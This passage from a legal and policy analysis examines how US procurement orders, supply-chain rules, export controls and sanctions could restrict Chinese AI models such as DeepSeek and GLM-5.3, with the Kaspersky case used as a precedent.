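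The clause covers only work on federal contracts, so a contractor could still use DeepSeek for its commercial customers. Many would presumably find it simpler to drop DeepSeek altogether, which would extend the order's effect into the private market. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes the DeepSeek restrictions as a sign that the government is relying more on supply-chain powers of this kind.

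### Defense and intelligence systems

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that both appear in full in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov and that neither includes reasons. Both orders are narrower than the civilian order, which also covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations.

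As a result, the Department of Agriculture has to remove another company's tool built on a DeepSeek derivative, but the Pentagon's FASCSA order may allow the same tool on systems with far more sensitive information. The Pentagon hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered derivatives safe, found the broader wording unworkable or was relying on other rules.

The annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It also restricted contractors' use of that AI in their work for the department. A defense contractor therefore has to check the statute as well as the order.

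Other Chinese developers may face restrictions through the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu on June 8, 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The fiscal 2024 defense act bars it from signing contracts with listed companies as of the end of that month, and from buying their products through other sellers as of mid-2027. The second ban could affect products that contain Alibaba's Qwen models, which are used in American software far more widely than Alibaba's contracts would indicate. But this ban exempts components, and a vendor could argue that a Qwen derivative inside a larger program is a component.

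Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 act by late November. That bill would be a good place to specify whether components include AI models and to give defense and civilian agencies the same definition of a derivative.

### Contract terms and state bans

GSA has instead adopted a contract clause that covers every developer. It took effect on October 19, the day DHS made the DeepSeek order public. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA put the clause into use ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's own back-office use.

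MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that, under the new terms, contractors generally have to keep government data on agreed premises or federally authorized cloud services, and can't train models on it without permission. They also have to report security incidents within 72 hours. These terms address the risk of data reaching China more precisely than the DeepSeek order does. DeepSeek's own service could hardly meet them, but an authorized American cloud running a Chinese model might, if no separate order barred the developer.

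The clause requires contractors to "maximize" their use of AI systems developed and operated in the United States. It does not ban foreign models, and GSA will have to decide how much worse or more expensive an American model can be before a contractor may offer a French or Chinese one.

Contractors also have to disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. This should reveal changes that a Chinese developer made to satisfy censors. On a plain reading, though, the requirement also covers an American developer that changed its model to comply with European law. Officials should therefore ask what the change was, since a yes alone is little evidence of danger. The contractor may not know. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a company building on someone else's model depends on the developer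 for this information but may still be responsible for providing it.

States acted sooner than DHS but usually more narrowly. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025. By mid-February Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from government devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed similar bans, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Tennessee later adopted restrictions. Several federal bodies, including the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department, also imposed bans well before the DHS order.

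Virginia Western's *New Virginia Policy Concerning DeepSeek AI* describes how the community college implemented such a ban by blocking the app on connected devices and restricting access to DeepSeek's websites across its network. A technician can do this in a day, and it stops students and staff from sending data to DeepSeek through the college's network. But the block doesn't detect a DeepSeek derivative inside software that the college buys, and students can still use the app over a mobile connection.

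### Whether the order leads to a communications listing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Telecom companies can't spend certain federal subsidies on listed products, and the FCC doesn't approve new listed equipment for sale. The law requires the FCC to add a product when the council that handles FASCSA cases, or a national security agency such as DHS, makes a "specific determination" that the product poses such a risk.

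The DeepSeek order doesn't by itself put the company on this list. The FCC would first have to treat the order or the council's recommendation as a specific determination, although the order addresses risks to federal systems, not communications networks. It would also have to conclude that an AI model is a communications product, which is doubtful for a set of weights and only a little more plausible for a chatbot.

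The Kaspersky case makes a listing more likely than this suggests. In 2022 the FCC added Kaspersky's security software to the list based on the 2017 DHS directive, which had also applied only to federal agencies. The commission has since used the list even more broadly, adding all foreign-made drones in December 2025 after a national security determination. It said it would revise that entry if the Pentagon or DHS cleared particular models (FCC 2026). So the administration could probably get DeepSeek's service listed if it supplied a determination written for that purpose. But few telecom companies are likely to spend rural broadband subsidies on a chatbot anyway, and Americans could still download DeepSeek's weights.

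## Prohibiting private transactions under supply-chain law

A FASCSA order binds federal agencies and their contractors, so it doesn't affect a bank or startup that runs a Chinese model for its own business. The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules are the existing power aimed most directly at foreign technology in private hands. In 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over technology from foreign adversaries and used IEEPA to let the Commerce Secretary prohibit private transactions involving it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, administers the regulations (15 CFR Part 791).

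The ICTS rules let Commerce forbid Americans to buy, install or use a foreign product, or allow it on conditions. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, controlled what foreigners could get from an American company.

### The legal test

*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2024) contains the current rules, which took effect in February 2025, and Commerce's explanations of them. To prohibit a transaction, Commerce has to show that there is a transaction, that it involves a covered technology and a developer with ties to a foreign adversary, and that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

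A transaction is any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation or use of a technology, or any "dealing in" it, which includes receiving and licensing, with or without payment. Importation includes electronic transmission. Commerce rejected a suggestion to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions because companies also give technology away, for instance as free antivirus services. It also refused commenters' requests for exceptions for research and for information in the public domain.

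The transaction also has to involve property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has some interest. IEEPA imposes this condition, so Commerce can't drop it. Ordinary imports meet it easily, but it may be the hardest part of the test to meet for published weights.

The technology requirement is easy to meet because the rules list artificial intelligence by name. A chatbot app would also qualify as a connected software application, and a model inside a power company's systems would qualify as part of critical infrastructure. Commerce used to cover some products only if they had more than a million users or sales. It dropped these thresholds because a product with few users can still be dangerous if, for example, those users have access to sensitive government information.

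The third element requires that a foreign adversary own, control or have jurisdiction over the developer. A company headquartered in Beijing qualifies, and Commerce doesn't have to show that the Chinese government directs it. A company based elsewhere also qualifies if Chinese owners have enough shares, board seats or contractual power to decide important matters. Even an American company's subsidiary in China may qualify, because it has to obey Chinese law. A company doesn't qualify merely because it employs Chinese nationals.

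The risk can take three forms: an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. Officials can consider, among other things, how severe and likely the harm is and whether a measure short of a ban would reduce it.

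The third form is broad enough to describe a model that writes exploits. But the emergency on which the rules are based concerns what foreign adversaries could do with their technology, while much of the danger from GLM-5.3 comes from criminals of any nationality who run their own copies. Commerce could argue that it doesn't matter who does the harm, but it would have a stronger case with risks that depend on the developer being Chinese, such as user data reaching the Chinese government or hidden behavior that the government could have ordered.

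### From referral to prohibition

The procedure has six steps:

1. Commerce opens a review, either on its own initiative or after another agency refers a case. It can also use information from private companies, including the developer's competitors, and it can require anyone to produce documents or answer questions under oath.
2. If the transaction appears to meet the test, Commerce sends its assessment to other departments, which have 21 days to comment.
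3. Commerce writes an initial determination, gives the departments at least 21 days' notice of it, and then serves it on the parties. If it can't identify the users, it can serve the supplier alone.
4. The parties have 30 days to respond, and Commerce can grant up to 30 more. They can dispute the facts or propose mitigation, meaning changes that would make the transaction safe enough to allow.
5. Commerce seeks the other departments' agreement. It can treat 14 days of silence as consent, and an objection has to come from a deputy secretary or someone of at least equal rank.
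6. Commerce issues a final determination that prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it with mitigation. The deadline is 180 days after it served the initial determination, but the Secretary can extend it. The document can't contain classified information.

If everyone uses the basic time allowed, the waiting periods come to

21 + 21 + 30 + 14 = 86 days.

If Commerce had finished its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, the day CAISI published its own, the order would have come on December 12, even with no extensions or drafting time. That would have been 109 days after Z.ai released the weights, much too late for a recall.

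The Secretary can depart from these steps if following all of them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security. This exception would have been most useful in the 11 days between Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and its release of the weights. Commerce could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing, but it might have ordered American repositories not to host the files. After the release, acting a few weeks sooner would have achieved much less.

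IEEPA sets the penalties. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A free download has no price, so the fixed amount would apply. On a plain reading, a party to a prohibited transaction can owe this penalty even if it didn't know about the prohibition. Someone who willfully violates an order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Senator Hawley's bill has the same maximums for individuals, so a sufficiently broad ICTS order could expose a student to the same sentence without a new law.

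### What the Kaspersky order stopped

Commerce first used this power to prohibit a company's products in 2024, in the case of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Justice Department had referred Kaspersky to Commerce on August 25, 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022 and served its initial determination in October 2023. It announced the prohibition on June 20, 2024, almost 34 months after the referral.

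Commerce easily found a foreign interest. A Russian company held the rights to the software, customers often had to accept a license agreement, and a Swiss subsidiary sold licenses to American users over the internet. The American seller belonged to a British company headquartered in Moscow. Data about threats on North American customers' machines went to servers in Switzerland.

The argument on risk was mostly about what Russia could make Kaspersky do. Russian law requires the company to help the security services, and antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, where it can see everything on a computer. Kaspersky's engineers could therefore have copied files, installed malware or withheld updates from chosen customers. Kaspersky proposed several technical safeguards and changes to its American operations and staffing. Commerce rejected them, partly because employees in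 Russia would still have had access.

Commerce also considered the software's effectiveness at catching viruses irrelevant. By the same reasoning, an American company couldn't avoid a prohibition on a Chinese model simply by showing that the model helps defenders.

The order stopped new sales and, from September 29, 2024, updates to software already in use. It also covered Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, including products sold under another name. Kaspersky announced that it would begin closing its American operations on July 20, according to International Trade Insights (2024).

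The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) urged existing customers to switch but promised that those who kept using the software would face no legal penalties. Letting them keep it worked reasonably well for antivirus software, which loses much of its value without updates. Cutting off updates also closed the main way Russia could have sent malicious code to the remaining users.

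Neither effect applies well to downloaded weights. A copy of GLM-5.3 will be as good at building exploits next year as it is today, and it has no connection to Z.ai that an order could cut. Kaspersky is therefore a poor precedent for a model that runs on someone else's machines, though it is a good one for a Chinese developer's own service.

### The connected-vehicle rule

Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products, as it did for connected vehicles, which exchange data with the outside world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* lists the rule's two preliminary notices, from March and September 2024. Commerce adopted the final rule in January 2025.

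From model year 2027, the rule bars companies from importing or selling passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from developers with Chinese or Russian ties. The ban on connectivity hardware, such as cellular and satellite equipment, generally starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new cars with this technology in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

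The duties fall on importers and manufacturers, not car owners, and cars from earlier model years can stay on the road. Companies that sell the new cars have to certify that they comply, so they need to find out where their software came from. An AI rule could require the same of hosts and software vendors, which would help more with hidden derivatives than an order that only names developers.

The rule exempts open-source software, but the exemption would cause problems if Commerce copied it into a rule on AI. It covers software whose complete human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, change and pass on. Models with published weights may not qualify, because the weights aren't human-readable and most developers don't publish the data and code that produced them. The exemption also ends when a company modifies the software for its own proprietary purposes and doesn't share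 the result. Under a similar AI rule, an unmodified copy of Qwen might be exempt while Airbnb's customized version was not. That difference would be hard to justify, since customizing the model doesn't increase its ties to China.

### Applying the test to the four routes

The test gives different answers depending on how a model reaches its American users:

| Route | Transaction | Foreign interest | Argument on risk |
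|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Yes | Clear, through the service and its terms | Strong. Data goes to China, and the developer can change or stop the service |
| American host | Yes | Arguable, through the license | Weak on data, better on hidden behavior |
| Downloaded private copy | Yes, even if free | Arguable, through the license | Misuse is a real danger, but an order would mostly bind people who don't misuse the model |
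| Derivative in another product | Yes | Weaker the further the product is from the original | Depends on what the derivative inherited |

The developer's own service resembles the Kaspersky case. Z.ai operates it, American customers accept Z.ai's terms, and their questions go to Z.ai's servers. The law also covers American intermediaries, because its definition of a transaction includes hosting applications for consumers to download. Commerce could therefore order an American app store to remove a Chinese chatbot.

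A free download is very probably a transaction under the rules, whose definition includes acquisition, installation and use. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face has acquired it, will usually install it and presumably intends to use it. Downloading it from an American repository shouldn't change this, since acquiring and using it in the United States still count. Commerce also treats new activity under an old contract as a new transaction, so by the same logic an order could cover each later use of an old copy. Commerce chose not to prohibit such use in the Kaspersky case.

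It is harder to tell whether a Chinese company still has an interest in weights it has given away. An American host that runs GLM-5.3 pays Z.ai nothing and sends it no data. Most of the facts Commerce relied on in the Kaspersky case are therefore missing, and any interest would have to rest on intellectual property and the license. American law has not settled whether anyone can hold a copyright in weights, because a training process produces them rather than a person. If nobody can, Z.ai's interest in a permissively licensed model is weak.

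Commerce has some good replies. The rules cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever", direct or indirect, and Commerce has said that even a tangential one can be enough if an adversary's company developed the technology. Z.ai has also kept some control over the full GLM-5.3, because its license requires the largest companies to undergo a security review. That gives Commerce a reasonably good argument against the biggest cloud providers. The argument is weaker for GLM-5.3 Flash, which has no such term, and for small hosts. Oddly, Commerce would then have more power over the hosts that Z.ai vets than over those that nobody vets.

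Commerce refused to exempt public-domain information, so published material gets no special treatment under the rules, but the statute still requires a foreign interest. A developer could weaken Commerce's case by giving up all rights to its model. IEEPA also protects some informational materials, so anyone challenging an order over weights can raise that as a separate objection in court.

Commerce's authority over derivatives is even less certain. Compressed copies of GLM-5.3 are the easiest case, because Z.ai developed nearly everything in them. Commerce could treat an American product that contains such a copy much like software that contains Kaspersky's code. Composer 2 is a harder case, because Moonshot developed the base model and Anysphere trained it further. Commerce has said that it can review software that an American makes "in collaboration with" a company under an adversary's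 control. But a company that downloads a model without ever contacting its developer is not collaborating in the ordinary sense.

The better argument is that a foreign adversary's company designed part of the product and that this part carries the risk. Commerce would need evidence that the danger survived the additional training, such as results from a hijacking test run on both the original model and the derivative. An order should also define a derivative as a model that started from the named developer's weights, which would exclude models trained only on Chinese models' answers.

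For hosts, mitigation may be more useful than prohibition. Commerce could let an American cloud company keep offering GLM-5.3 if it isolated the model from the internet, kept customer data in the United States and let CAISI test the model for hijacking. Such an agreement would address risks that the host can control. Mitigation worked badly for Kaspersky because the supplier in Russia controlled the software, whereas an American host controls its own copy of the weights. A host that broke the agreement could face penalties or a full prohibition. Commerce can't make similar agreements for private copies because it doesn't know who has them.

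### Developers outside the adversary countries

This power covers developers outside the designated adversary countries only if people or companies from those countries own or control them. The list includes China, with Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia, but not France. If a French company published a model as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3, Commerce could not use the ICTS rules against it.

Commerce's authority can extend to companies outside China. A developer in Singapore would be covered if Chinese owners controlled it. A French product built on Qwen might also be covered because Alibaba developed part of it, but Commerce would face the same difficulties as with an American derivative.

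The Secretary can add to the list. Some commenters asked Commerce to rule out countries with US defense treaties, and it declined. The executive order also allows Commerce to designate a foreign company or individual as an adversary. But the definition requires a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct "significantly adverse" to American security. Publishing a capable model would be a very weak basis for designating a company from an allied country, and doing so would probably cause serious diplomatic harm.

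An order against Chinese developers could therefore move American customers to an equally capable French model. The order would succeed if the concern were Chinese access to data, but it would achieve very little if the concern were exploits.

### The draft rule of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Axios reported this a year later, citing one unnamed source close to the administration. Other officials blocked the draft, and its text has never become public. Outsiders don't know whether it covered downloads, how it dealt with derivatives, or whether Commerce's lawyers thought they had solved the problem of the foreign interest.

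The White House was also considering an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security. Hosts would find it hard to honestly guarantee the security of any model, since no test can rule out a hidden trigger. A mitigation agreement that lists specific precautions would be easier to comply with and enforce.

No successor to the draft had appeared by late November 2026. eCFR's July 2026 copy of the *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations* has a subpart for connected vehicles but none for AI models. In August, one expert told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated. The November rules described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) cover remote access to American chips but don't restrict Americans' use of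 Chinese models.

### A narrow order and a broad one

If Commerce tried again, it could start with an order against a single developer's service. An order against Z.ai, for example, would bar the company and its affiliates from providing hosted models to people in the United States, directly or through another company's product. It would also bar American app stores and marketplaces from offering the service. Customers would get about 100 days to switch to another service, as Kaspersky's did, and the order would not apply to downloaded weights.

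Commerce could justify this order by citing the Chinese government's power over data held in China, provided it gathered evidence of how Z.ai handles that data. The order would stop American companies from sending customer records to Z.ai. It would also apply to a disguised Z.ai service like Ox Alpha, although a marketplace can only remove a model once it knows who is behind it. To make the order fair, Commerce should penalize a marketplace only if it knew, or should have found out, that the model was Z.ai's.

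The order would not address most of what made GLM-5.3 alarming. Criminals could keep their copies and download new ones, American hosts could continue selling access, and derivatives would remain in other companies' products. Moonshot and Alibaba could also keep serving American customers until Commerce completed a separate case against each.

Commerce could go a little further and forbid American hosts from adding new Z.ai releases while letting them keep the current ones. This would resemble the ban on Kaspersky's updates. Hosts would have time to replace the existing models as they slowly fell behind, which would reduce dependence on Z.ai without a sudden disruption. However, attackers could still get each new model from a repository abroad.

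A broad rule, modeled on the one for connected vehicles, would bar American hosts, repositories and software vendors from offering models from any Chinese developer, or derivatives of those models. It would also require them to certify where their models came from. Commerce took about ten and a half months to go from its first notice on connected vehicles to a final rule, and Chinese developers may release two generations of models in that much time. But a broad rule would also cover future models, so officials wouldn't have to start again with each release.

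Commerce would have to decide whether to cover every Chinese model or only the capable ones. If it chose a capability threshold, someone would have to test each new model and its important derivatives. The rule would also need a way to authorize use by defenders, such as Hugging Face's security team. The general ICTS procedure has no licensing process, though the connected-vehicle rule lets companies apply for authorizations.

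Even this rule would miss copies that people already have, downloads from foreign repositories and attackers abroad. It would miss equally dangerous models from France or the United States. Vendors who don't know what their suppliers' software contains could also certify it wrongly.

The narrow order is much easier to defend on current evidence because it targets a risk that Z.ai's own service creates and that an order can end. For the broad rule, Commerce would have to show that American companies' use of published weights endangers national security even when Z.ai has no access to the machines running them. The best evidence would be a hidden flaw in the weights that testers could reproduce, but no one has published one serious enough to justify a ban.

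## Using export controls and sanctions against foreign developers

Export controls are poorly suited to restricting foreign AI models in the US market because they govern what Americans provide to foreigners. The Commerce Department applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require licenses to send certain goods, software and technology to foreign countries or foreign people. Commerce could use them against Anthropic in June because Anthropic was serving foreigners from the United States, but it can't use them to stop a Beijing company from publishing a model.

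Chinese export controls, rather than American ones, could stop a Chinese model from reaching the United States. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would restrict exports of the most advanced Chinese models, including their weights. The criteria include having at least 2 trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten. The Chinese government says it worries about attacks on critical infrastructure, a concern close to that of the US government. But the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises easy licensing for open-source AI, so it would not affect GLM-5.3 and might not restrict its successor.

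The United States can deny a foreign developer American chips, technology, money and computing power. These measures can hurt the developer and perhaps slow its next model, but they don't necessarily affect Americans who use the models it has already published.

### What happened after Commerce listed Z.ai

The Entity List names foreign parties that Americans need a license to supply. Commerce added ten companies, Z.ai and related firms, on January 16, 2025. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), their AI research was advancing China's military modernization. Exporters now need a license to send them anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even ordinary items that most other customers can buy freely, and Commerce reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

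Listing a company is much quicker than issuing an ICTS prohibition. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides by majority vote, and Commerce doesn't have to invite public comment first. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

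The list also includes organizations from countries that aren't adversaries. The notice that added Z.ai, for example, also revised an entry for Indian nuclear organizations. Commerce could therefore list a French developer, and the listing might hurt it more than it hurt Z.ai. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that serious AI projects outside the United States and China still depend on Nvidia's chips and mostly on American partners. But listing a French developer would do serious diplomatic harm. France's president already complained in June that Washington could switch off American models overnight.

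Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* reported that Z.ai said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business. A newly blacklisted company would probably say that anyway. But 19 months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and it also offers models through Amazon's cloud. The listing clearly didn't keep Z.ai's models out of the United States. It may still have slowed the company down, since nobody knows what Z.ai would have built with unrestricted access to American chips.

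DeepSeek isn't on the list, although the committee approved adding it in 2025. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that the administration delayed listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. As of June 2026, Commerce had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade.

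### What a listing lets Americans do

Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* went further than Axios's July report and said that American companies would probably need a license to use a listed developer's technology. Both reports get the direction of the license requirement wrong. It applies when a listed company receives something, and a person who downloads GLM-5.3 sends nothing to Z.ai.

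Paying Z.ai for access is also allowed. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a subscription payment is none of these.

Export controls can restrict what customers type into Z.ai's service. An engineer who pastes an unpublished design for an industrial pump into its chatbot is sending technology to a listed company, and probably needs a license to do so. The same engineer could put the design into a copy of GLM-5.3 on an American server without sending Z.ai anything. National Law Review warns that companies handling export-controlled material can break the rules through how they use a Chinese model. This limits how businesses can use Z.ai's own service, but it doesn't prevent ordinary uses such as drafting a cover letter.

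The rule can also hinder security work. An American researcher who discovers a flaw in GLM-5.3 might need a license to send Z.ai the unpublished technical details. After listing Huawei in 2019, Commerce issued a temporary license that allowed Americans to report security flaws to the company. The same exception would make sense for AI developers because their customers benefit when someone reports a flaw.

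An American host can run a listed developer's published model for its own customers, because nothing goes back to the developer. The security review in Z.ai's model license may create a difficulty for the largest hosts. If Z.ai asks for unpublished details of a cloud company's systems, the company could need an export license to hand them over, which Commerce would presumably refuse. The listing might therefore block a host, but only because of a review requirement that Z.ai could drop.

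So a listing would not legally bar Americans from using a model. It may still deter some of them, because a bank's lawyers, for example, might tell it to avoid any listed company rather than work out what is allowed. Z.ai remains on Amazon's cloud, which suggests that this effect has limits.

### Published weights and private letters

Section 734.7 of the EAR also excludes published software and technology, so they are generally no longer subject to the regulations once they are freely available to the public. Harvard Law Review connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

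The exclusion has some odd results for open-weight models. An American can send Z.ai an exact copy of the published GLM-5.3 without a license. If an American company privately improves the model, it probably needs a license to give Z.ai the new weights. But it can publish them for anyone to download, including Z.ai.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published material, as it has for files that let a machine produce a gun. Those files can remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous AI models might stop Americans from publishing weights for foreigners to download, but it would not restrict Americans from downloading weights from abroad.

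An existing control on weights has the same gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration began to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including some trained abroad on American chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that open-weight models were exempt. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025, but National Law Review says that Commerce only announced it would stop enforcing the rule and never removed the text. If that is right, Commerce could revive the control without writing a new rule. A Chinese developer could then escape the control by publishing its weights, which officials worried about misuse would want to prevent.

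Commerce can also impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic. In April 2025 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. Commerce reversed its position three months later, again without publishing anything.

These letters are effective against American suppliers. For example, Commerce could write to a company that sells chips or specialized software to Moonshot without putting Moonshot on the Entity List. Commerce would have a much weaker case for ordering Hugging Face to stop distributing GLM-5.3, because the files are already public and an export restriction would at most cover downloads by foreigners.

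### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June letter to Anthropic was based on the assumption that letting a foreigner use a model amounts to exporting it. The letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the law treats the technology as if it had gone to the person's home country.

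Harvard Law Review's analysis, published that month, argues that access is probably not a release. Fable's users never see its weights or code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

The government could reply that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the EAR exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export.

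Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats each answer as a possible export. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item, those instructions might be controlled technology. This avoids the problem with release, since the user certainly receives the answer. But Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

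*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is safer to stop access first and argue about the details later. This is a reasonable argument for having such a power, but it does less to show that the current regulations provide it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that the rules deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, so they fit poorly with a service that anyone can use at any time. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the Commerce Department's reading of the rules.

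Even if the government wins that argument, it gains little against foreign models. When an American uses Z.ai's service, the answer comes from China, so it isn't a US export. When someone runs a downloaded copy, no provider is involved and nothing crosses a border. The theory could apply to an American host that lets foreigners use GLM-5.3, although the host would point out that the weights are already public. If Commerce still prevailed, foreigners would lose access to the Chinese model on American servers, but Americans could continue to use it there.

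### What blocking sanctions would prohibit

Treasury's sanctions are a different tool from the Entity List. Axios reported that the options under discussion include the Entity List, while The Decoder describes a "sanctions list." Under IEEPA, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can block a foreign company, which freezes its property in the United States and generally forbids Americans to do business with it, including buying from it or selling to it.

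| What an American does | If the developer is on the Entity List | If Treasury blocks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and runs published weights | Allowed | Unclear |
| Pays for the developer's own service | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Sends the developer unpublished engineering data | Usually needs a license | Generally prohibited |
| Hosts published weights without dealing with the developer | Allowed | Unclear |
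| Hosts the model and shares revenue with the developer | Allowed, except for technology sent back | Prohibited |
| Sells chips to the developer | Needs a license | Prohibited |
| Rents computing power to the developer | Traditionally outside the EAR | Prohibited |

Sanctions on Z.ai would end its paid business with Americans almost at once, unless Treasury licensed an exception, for example to give customers time to move to another service. American payment companies would have to refuse its transactions, app stores would have to drop its app, and cloud companies could no longer serve it. Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services.

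Sanctions on Z.ai would also affect the biggest hosts of GLM-5.3. They couldn't go through Z.ai's security review, because that would mean dealing with a blocked company, and without the review they would have no license to sell access to the full model. Smaller hosts don't need the review, so they could argue that they have no dealings with Z.ai.

Free use is harder to classify. Someone who downloads a copy of GLM-5.3 posted by a volunteer pays Z.ai nothing and provides it no service. Treasury would have to argue that the weights are still Z.ai's property, which raises the same uncertainty about copyright and licenses as an ICTS order. Users could also cite IEEPA's exemption for informational materials in their defense.

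The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, including software that ran automatically on a public network. Treasury later clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss the open-source code. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the parts of the software nobody could change or control were not property that Treasury could block. Published weights are similar because Z.ai can't take them back or stop anyone from running them. But Z.ai claims rights in them through a license, so the precedent helps users but doesn't settle whether Treasury could block the weights.

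Treasury sanctions would be more effective against Z.ai's Hugging Face account. Hosting the account is a service to Z.ai, so Hugging Face would probably have to close it. Z.ai would lose its main channel for publishing new models to Americans, though volunteers could repost them from a Chinese site within hours. The sanctions would also prevent American security companies from working with Z.ai before a release. Z.ai's chosen partners had an 11-day head start with GLM-5.3, and excluding American defenders from the next head start would make the country slightly less safe.

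Blocking sanctions would hurt a Chinese developer's American business far more than the Entity List would, but they would do little about private copies of its models, which are the main concern with exploits.

### The case for punishing distillation

Treasury has threatened sanctions over how Chinese developers train their models, rather than what the models can do. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox Business on July 21 that the United States could sanction foreign companies for stealing from American ones. PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over 'IP Theft' by Chinese AI Labs* (2026) reports that he also mentioned American "watermarks" found on Chinese models. He didn't explain what these were. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude might have learned to do so from Claude's answers or from text on the internet.

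In a post the next day, he limited the threat to covert distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", according to Güldoğan (2026) in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's most detailed case, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development work.

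American developers block customers in China, so according to the agencies, the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations". They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them, and tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is particularly useful for training. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

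The evidence on individual companies is thinner. The agencies list the American models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot targeted, but they show no account records or comparisons of training data. Some of this may be secret for good reasons. Separating distillation from ordinary use is also hard. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

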